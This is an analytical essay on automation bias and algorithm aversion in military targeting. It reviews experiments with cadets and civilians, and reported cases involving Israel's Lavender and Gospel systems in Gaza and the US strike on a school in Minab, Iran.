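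The measure also requires many decisions made under stable conditions, which a crew that is learning or getting tired does not provide. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early demonstration of the model, is only a proof of concept. Because the measure is an average, it cannot show how much one officer contributed to one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes separate measures for single events. One estimates how much the person's own information, rather than the machine's, shaped their assessment of the situation. Another estimates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew.

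Douer and Meyer also distinguish this causal responsibility from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. They worry that an operator who could contribute very little may be blamed for a machine's error. That would be unfair to someone who lacked the time or independent information to check. But a low share can also result from the operator's neglect. An officer who approves every recommendation without opening the file has a statistical share of zero, even if he or she had time to read it and authority to refuse.

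## What have experiments found?

An officer who has the time, evidence and authority to reject a wrong recommendation may still accept it. Experiments can measure how often this happens because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. So far the results conflict. In one experiment, when a robot disagreed with civilians' decisions about whether to kill, they reversed most of those decisions, although the robot was answering at random. In another, AI labels had no detectable effect on whether Australian cadets opened fire. In a third, Israeli military personnel tended to resist a targeting tool's advice. The results probably differ partly because only some participants could check the advice against something in front of them.

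### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first completed five untimed practice rounds and learned whether each answer was right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, five easier and five harder, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the aircraft clearly.

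After most answers, participants saw an identification from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could switch to it. The researchers described some teammates as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so even a "tested" teammate was wrong about half the time.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the people least familiar with AI had a 19 per cent chance of switching. The chance was 29 per cent for people with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more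 come closer to relying on it the right amount.

The switching rates alone don't establish this, because a person who switched often could have been correcting mistakes. The accuracy of the switches supports the theory better. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that ended in the right answer rose with background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. But the sample included few real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants fully answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

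Other influences were small. Harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points, and describing the adviser as well tested raised it by about two. People who got every practice round right switched to AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with just over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

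| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are shares of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half the total, so the rates roughly double. The second pair is also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and attitudes to it, but this changes little. Without the adjustment, the rates are 7.8 per cent (20 errors in about 258 rounds) and 18.0 per cent (143 in about 796).

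The higher pair of figures is the better guide to how often someone accepts a wrong recommendation, but it understates the risk that wrong advice will change a correct first answer. There were only two possible answers, so when a participant's first answer was wrong, wrong advice agreed with it. The denominator includes those rounds, even though the participant had no correct answer to abandon.

The gap between the groups is too large to be explained by chance. The adjusted estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. The cause of the gap is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have made the cadets more discerning, but West Point selects its students rather than admitting them at random, and fewer than half of the cadets whom the researchers contacted completed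 the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

The two groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the other group in 2025. By then, far more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but it concerns people's ability to do the task, not their willingness to take a machine's advice. Civilians tested in 2025 might have been more sceptical of it.

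The adjusted analysis also gives little evidence that education about AI explains the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets knew much more about AI, but people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. West Point may have helped in some other way, such as by teaching cadets to make decisions under pressure, or it may attract people who are harder to sway.

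One result suggests that the cadets considered the source of the advice. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases. Test results would be a sensible guide to how much to trust a tool in a real headquarters, but they were no help in the experiment because the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other.

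The experiment could measure commission errors but not omission errors, because participants always gave an answer before any advice arrived.

### What the "algorithm aversion" figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the article describes an analysis of advice that contradicted it. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there were about 519 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516.

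The researchers treated any failure to switch answers as a rejection of the AI's advice. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and kept that answer after the AI agreed would apparently count as having rejected correct advice.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the result. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, the AI's answer matched theirs in about 199 rounds. In the other 59, the AI corrected a wrong first answer, and the cadets rejected about 30 of those corrections, or half. The estimate depends heavily on how accurate the first answers were. The cadets would have rejected 62 per cent of the corrections if 70 per cent of their first answers were right, and 26 per cent if 85 per cent were right.

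For the civilians, the same method gives a rejection rate of 80 per cent. But it also implies that they accepted 35 per cent of the AI's wrong corrections and only 20 per cent of its right ones, which is hard to believe because they could see the aircraft. Their practice scores probably understate how well they did later. The published totals are not enough to work out either group's true rate of aversion.

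The measure also can't exceed about 50 per cent, because the AI was right in only about half the rounds. Someone who ignored it completely would score close to 50 per cent, even if all their own answers were correct. Both groups seldom switched, so both scored near this maximum. Their similar scores of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent therefore don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI, and the gap between 44.4 and 3.9 per cent doesn't show that cadets erred mainly through distrust.

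### Australian cadets and labelled video

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for their paper *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet played a gunner covering colleagues from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Cadets watched 12 of the 24 scenarios the researchers had filmed, each about 20 seconds long, and clicked a mouse to shoot. In some, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in others, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The clips carried correct AI labels, wrong ones or none.

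The same team, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives a fuller account in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The first 54 cadets saw clear film. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they blurred the film and tested another 27 cadets.

| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
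|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred film | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The account presents these percentages as results for the cabin clips alone, but they match the totals for all the clips. On blurred film, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, which is almost certainly chance. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each set of clips. For correct labels, the coefficients were 0.00 and 0.44 on clear film, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.39. On blurred film they were 0.14 and −0.27, with standard errors of 0.30 and 0.40. None of these coefficients was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is about twice the standard error.

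The experiment could still have missed an important effect, such as wrong labels causing one extra mistake in every ten decisions. Each kind of label appeared in about 216 decisions on clear film and 108 on blurred film. If every decision were independent, an experiment of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points on clear film, or about 18 points on blurred film, where labels seem most likely to matter.

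The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and wrong labels were as common as correct ones. With only two possible decisions, such a label is no more useful than a coin toss. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. That was sensible here, but giving up on a tool after one mistake in 20 would be algorithm aversion.

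Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw because they felt confident in it. This fits the cadets' ratings, but their confidence was not always justified, because the camera had an unusual shape and often looked like a threat. For clear film with wrong labels and a figure in military clothing, the researchers used their model to estimate a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when the figure held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when it held a camera, which means the cadets usually shot an unarmed person.

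A correct label could have prevented some of those mistakes. The model showed no general benefit from correct labels in these clips, but it did not include a separate test of whether they helped with the camera. That would have been the most useful comparison, because the cadets most needed help there.

### Reversing a decision to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) deliberately made participants unsure of what they had seen. They told 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to imagine that they were directing drone strikes, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Eight grey images appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random.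 The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kill decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer almost every time and became more confident in it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a humanlike robot with gestures and facial expressions disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

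Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that participants might have worked out that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. That would have been very difficult, because two independent observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time disagree in about 40 per cent of cases, or about five times in the 12 trials, and the random robot disagreed about six times. Participants never learned whether an answer had been right, so they had no other way to tell a useless robot from one as accurate as they were.

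Whether reversing an answer is a mistake also depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were unrelated to those of the laboratory participants. It would then have been right in 78 per cent of disagreements, and people who reversed only 58 per cent of their answers would have been relying on it too little. The experiment shows that people will defer to a machine without evidence that it is reliable. It does not show that they defer too much to a machine that has proved reliable.

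The participants were civilians, and the researchers stress that the task did not resemble a real military procedure. A closer military parallel would be an officer who sees a brief radar track, can't replay it, and then learns that the software classifies it differently. Imagery analysts are less comparable to the participants because they can normally replay the video.

### Advice on strikes and on whom to sacrifice

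*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes research that came closer to actual targeting. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the tool gave explanations, participants became less averse and considered its recommendations more thoughtfully.

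This is the most important evidence against the common fear that officers will approve whatever a targeting tool proposes. The participants served in the military and far outnumbered those in the cadet studies, and the screen resembled one from a real system. However, the interpretation of the result depends on what the researchers counted as aversion. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the researchers compared strike recommendations from AI with those from human analysts, and the second experiment added three pieces of source data. Preferring the human analyst is a mistake only if the AI is at least as accurate. Likewise, explanations improve decisions only if they make people more willing to accept good recommendations than bad ones.

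Military personnel can also be easy to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. Sparing all the civilians would result in about six million deaths in total, and sparing all the soldiers would result in about four million.

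The adviser first urged the cadets to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, including 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The nearly identical rates suggest that the robot had no special authority, though with so few cadets the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer only because they were asked again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so changing it was not necessarily a sign of automation bias. But a commander who weighs expected civilian deaths against a military advantage makes a similar kind of judgement, and about half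 of these cadets changed their answer after a single written recommendation.

Other research examines which AI systems officers would trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which participants evaluate hypothetical systems that differ in several features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members had doubts about working with machines in a war against a major power, and that their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, apparent effectiveness and regulation.

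These surveys are useful for learning which assurances officers want before they adopt a tool, but less useful for predicting what an officer will do with a particular recommendation. In a comparison of West Point cadets and civilians, people's attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis, although the cadets were more sceptical that AI is generally more accurate than people and followed wrong advice less often.

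### Why do the results differ?

The rates are not directly comparable because the aircraft figures below are shares of all rounds with wrong advice, while the drone figures are shares of cases in which the robot disagreed. The contrast is still too large for this difference in denominators to explain easily.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | US cadets | Yes, against the aircraft | Followed 8% of wrong advice |
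| Kahn and colleagues | Young civilians | Yes, against the aircraft | Followed 18% of wrong advice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Australian cadets | Usually, against the film | No detectable effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | No, only from memory | Reversed 58–67% of identifications |
| Tossell and colleagues | US cadets | No, a moral choice | 48% changed their answer |

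The most promising explanation for these differences is whether people could check the advice. Civilians followed 18 per cent of wrong advice when the aircraft was in front of them, but reversed around 60 per cent of their judgements when they had to rely on memory. Cadets showed a similar contrast between identifying aircraft and deciding whom to sacrifice, so the results can't be explained simply by soldiers resisting machines more than civilians do. The role of checking remains an inference, because the tasks differed in many other ways and no experiment varied only the ability to check.

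Many staff decisions fall between these extremes. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), by Mary Frame and colleagues, concerns planning routes for gathering intelligence, where a planner has to weigh the distance between sites against limits on when to visit them. *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, by Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, uses a similar problem about dispatching delivery trucks. A planner can see a whole recommended route on a map and still not know whether a better one exists. Finding out requires comparing alternatives, which is much more work than looking again at the tail of an aircraft.

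The Australian cadets could catch the AI making a mistake, and a "rifle" label beside an obvious phone is more persuasive than a general warning. This is a more likely reason for their scepticism than the warning about wrong labels, which Dobos and colleagues offer as another explanation. Holbrook's robot also introduced itself as fallible, and people deferred to it anyway.

Difficulty matters partly because it affects how sure people feel. In the laboratory version of the drone experiment, participants who kept their initial answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed it. In the Australian results, however, the cadets remained confident even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred film than with clear film. An operator who misidentifies an object without any doubt has no reason to consult the tool, even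 if it is right.

People can defer to bad advice even without time pressure. Holbrook's participants saw the marked images only briefly but could then think for as long as they liked, though they couldn't see the symbols again. Time pressure may still matter when the evidence remains available, as the earlier face-matching research suggests. The aircraft experiments can't isolate its effect, because the harder rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft. The Australian clips were slow enough that some cadets felt no urgency, so they had time to rely on what they saw.

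Reluctance to kill may help explain why high stakes seem to have opposite effects in the two studies. Israeli personnel became more averse to the AI when more civilians were at risk, while Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot despite the reminder about children. But in both of Holbrook's experiments, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they may have been reluctant to kill as well as inclined to trust the machine. That reluctance would look like algorithm aversion when a tool recommends a strike, and like deference when it recommends holding fire. It can't fully explain the Israeli result if the participants were also choosing between AI and human analysts, since a person who only wanted to avoid killing would reject both.

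## What do Gaza and Iran show?

The Israeli military personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments tended to resist a targeting tool's advice. Israeli intelligence officers who served early in the war in Gaza described nearly the opposite, approving a system's nominations within seconds. Both accounts could be true, because participants in an experiment are free to reject advice, while officers in a war follow orders about how much to check. Researchers studying operators' judgement in Gaza therefore have to separate the officers' own choices from their commanders' orders. The American strike on a school in Iran is also difficult to interpret because, although staff may have trusted software too much, the error was in a record that people had failed to correct for years.

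### How Gospel and Lavender nominated targets

Most of what the public knows about the two Israeli systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who described Gospel in +972 Magazine in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024. Gospel processes intelligence about places and recommends buildings to an analyst as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Abraham's sources said that each target's file included an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill.

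Lavender nominated people as suspected fighters. Six intelligence officers, all anonymous, told Abraham that the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known fighter or frequently changing phones. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and staff chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect. In the first weeks of the war, the list of suspects reached as many as 37,000 names.

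The same officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the nominations by hand. They found that about 90 per cent of these people had links to Hamas, and the army then authorised general use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

The accuracy measured in the sample may not have held. The sources said that the cut-off changed over time, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought police officers and civil defence workers onto the list. A sample taken at one cut-off doesn't show how accurate the list is at a lower one. The system also misidentified people who shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that a fighter had once owned. A reviewer who reads only the system's file can't easily detect such errors.

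### Twenty seconds

One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each nomination and handled dozens a day. The main check was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women. At 20 seconds each, about 17 people could approve all 37,000 names in one 12-hour shift. The check would catch a woman using her brother's phone, but not a civilian man with the same name as a fighter.

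The officers also recalled something resembling the complacency that laboratory researchers have described. They checked nominations more fully at first, but once the system had proved right most of the time, they checked only the person's sex. This could be automation bias, but the short check also became the procedure. The sources said that the army did not require them to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence, and that they were to treat a nomination much like an order. An officer could therefore do only the short check without particularly trusting the system.

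The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender to the Guardian as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said analysts must examine every target independently.

The Guardian then reported on a video that makes the first part of this denial hard to accept. In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how the unit had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown Hamas members by starting from known ones. He also said that people made the decisions, which agrees with the second part of the denial but doesn't show how carefully they decided.

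In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that, according to its sources, the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to corroborate a Lavender nomination but reduced this to one during the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained staff in the Gaza Division attacked people without any corroboration. The reduction to one was a command decision, whereas the attacks without corroboration look more like over-reliance by operators, though pressure from their superiors could also explain them. The military told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

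### Permitted harm

Commanders also decided how many bystanders an attack could kill. Abraham's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The limit had usually been far lower in earlier wars. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully.

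A hypothetical calculation shows how much these limits matter. Suppose officers approve 100 attacks on homes, ten of them on the wrong person, and each kills 15 bystanders. The attacks kill 1,500 bystanders and ten misidentified people. A perfect reviewer would cancel the ten mistaken attacks and prevent 160 of these deaths, or 11 per cent. A commander who allowed only attacks that would kill at most five bystanders would prevent at least 1,000. These figures are not estimates of actual deaths, because 15 is a reported limit rather than an average. But if a tenth of the nominations are wrong, a reviewer who catches every misidentification prevents only about a tenth of the attacks.

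Software also influenced the estimates of civilian harm. Abraham's sources described a program that reduced the pre-war number of residents in a house by the share of people who seemed to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as having five. Even when this average is right for the neighbourhood, it can badly undercount the people in a house where three displaced families are sheltering. An officer who applied the limit strictly could therefore still approve an attack that exceeded it.

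Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when a listed person entered his family home. Hours could pass before the bomb fell, and the sources said it sometimes killed the family after the man had left. In those cases, staff had not rechecked his location, and the sources said the army did not require them to do so for low-ranking targets.

The accounts from Gaza therefore support the claim that the military reduced human review because it wanted many targets quickly and the tool seemed accurate enough. Automation bias among individual officers is plausible, and the shrinking checks are some evidence for it, but the officers' orders could have produced the same behaviour. Even less is known about how analysts reviewed Gospel's recommendations. The military said in 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Such a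 match could mean that the system was accurate or that the analyst was simply agreeing with it.

The military's approval logs could help decide between the two explanations. They might show how long each officer spent on a file, whether they opened the underlying intelligence, and how often they refused approval. If officers under the same orders differed widely in how much they checked, and those who had seen many correct nominations checked less, that would suggest automation bias. If nearly everyone did the required minimum from the day the procedure changed, the rule would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need the original sample of several hundred names to see whether the people who checked it used any evidence that Lavender had not.

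### The pace of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The total reached 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor. American forces therefore hit an average of at least one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 450 a day for the rest of the month.

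Staff had identified many targets before the campaign, so the interval between strikes does not measure how long they had to examine each one. The Israeli military said that Israel and the United States had spent thousands of hours identifying sites beforehand, and the United States had kept target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades. Staff added hundreds more locations in the last weeks before the campaign. But three people familiar with American vetting told The Washington Post that staff may not have vetted some of the older targets again, given the campaign's speed and scale.

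Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He also argued that leaders had mistaken the pace of strikes for progress towards victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

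### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, in the southern city of Minab, stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base in 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. Google Earth shows a play area from 2017. According to ProPublica, maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

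An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's authoritative target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises these findings from a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in June 2026. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had remained on the list for years and what analysts can formally do when they doubt a target.

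The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, its age does not fully explain the mistake, because the wall, entrances and play area were already there. A reviewer may have anchored on the label "naval facility", or nobody may have looked at the picture closely.

On the morning of 28 February, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the attack on Minab at about 10:45, but one father told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted two missiles that hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes.

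The missiles almost certainly went where the military had aimed them. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. A preliminary military inquiry reached a similar conclusion in March. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that the Oman Observer republished as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area, so it is uncertain how the target was labelled.

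The death tolls also differ. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports the count by Airwars, which spent months identifying victims by name. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN mission's figures, and Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the Iranian figures.

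| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |

Airwars's count is the best documented. The Iranian figure of 168 children may be a mistake, because state media had earlier given 168 as the total number of dead. The same report counts only 14 adults, whereas Airwars identified 34.

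### Warnings and missing reviewers

There were other missed chances besides the 2019 note. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date and needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that analysts could not update everything before the war began. Senior commanders still approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

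If these sources are right, commanders went ahead despite a correct warning from a computer system, which is the reverse of automation bias. They may have distrusted the warning, which would be algorithm aversion, or believed it and accepted the risk. A commander also can't easily tell which entry is a school from a warning attached to a great many old entries.

The military had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

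A civilian-harm team might have provided another check. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a programme to reduce civilian deaths, and about 200 people eventually worked on it. Their job was to map where civilians lived and worked before an attack, and to keep the no-strike list up to date. Former staff told ProPublica that the Trump administration had removed about 90 per cent of the programme. The team at Central Command fell from ten people to one, although the command refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre until the cuts, told Associated Press that staff there already knew the no-strike list was out of date.

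The effect of the cuts on this strike depends on what the team would otherwise have done. At half an hour per target, ten people could check 1,000 targets in 50 hours each, while one person would need more than 12 working weeks. Former staff say the work would have begun months before the war, so a full team could plausibly have checked every target planned for the first day. Checking an ordinary map might have been enough to find the school. But Bryant's remark suggests the larger organisation had not kept its list current. The team would also have had to get its finding into the database, which the 2019 analyst's note never reached.

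### Four accounts of AI's role

Within days of the deadly school strike in Iran, many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor on 18 March, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed people instead. They said the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add that information to the database.

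Bloomberg's June report fits this account, since it traced the error to the unseen note and the unconnected databases. Its September investigation, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review, described a larger role for software. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

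A newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration gives more detail from the same investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). It reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. No civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The headline goes further than the article, which lists over-reliance on AI as one of three failures, alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts.

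David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with targeting but that a person had made the final decision.

| Account | Basis | AI's part in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign | Not to blame, and might have caught the error |
| Bloomberg, June | Findings about the databases | A minor one beside the missed note |
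| Bloomberg, September | People involved in the unpublished review | Recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much |
| Petraeus, October | Personal assessment | Helped with targeting, while a person decided |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People could have left a false entry in the database, Maven could have put that entry on the list for the first day, and an officer could then have approved it. Even if Petraeus is right, automation bias remains possible, because by definition it affects a person who still makes the decision. Albergotti's sources spoke six months before the people involved in the review did, so the September account has better evidence for what happened inside Central Command. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and those in September may have had their own reasons to blame a supplier's software or a political decision to cut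 staff.

Albergotti's report overstates the point when it calls this an error that AI would be unlikely to make. Software that compared old and new satellite images could have found the wall, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But AI can catch such errors only if someone uses it to check for them, and a system that ranks targets from the existing database will repeat the database's mistakes. Reviewers could have referred the Minab site for comparison by computer vision, but it is unclear whether they did.

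### What explains the Minab strike?

The best-supported explanation is that one outdated record misled a whole chain of reviewers. The preliminary inquiry, the later reports and the history of the site all point to it. Repeated reviews gave little protection because the reviewers apparently relied on the same record. Maven's recommendation of the site added no independent evidence either, although an officer may have taken it as a sign that someone had checked the target recently.

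Such an error does not require AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a hospital in 2015 and on an aid worker's family in Kabul in 2021. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI could speed up this kind of error.

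Maven's speed probably contributed, but the evidence is indirect. A staff that needed hours to build each list might have attacked fewer sites on the first day, or noticed the school while preparing the file. It might equally have copied the old entry by hand. That entry had passed several reviews before the war, presumably under less time pressure.

Over-reliance on Maven is a reported cause, but not yet an established one. The most specific claim is that staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If they looked less carefully because no flag appeared, they made an omission error. This seems to contradict CNN's report that alerts did appear and commanders bypassed them. Both reports could be right if the alerts were in the target-development platform and the staff saw only Maven, or if senior commanders knew of the alerts and their subordinates did not. Common Dreams, also relaying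 CNN, reported that the warnings reached senior military officials. It is not publicly known whether those officials passed them on.

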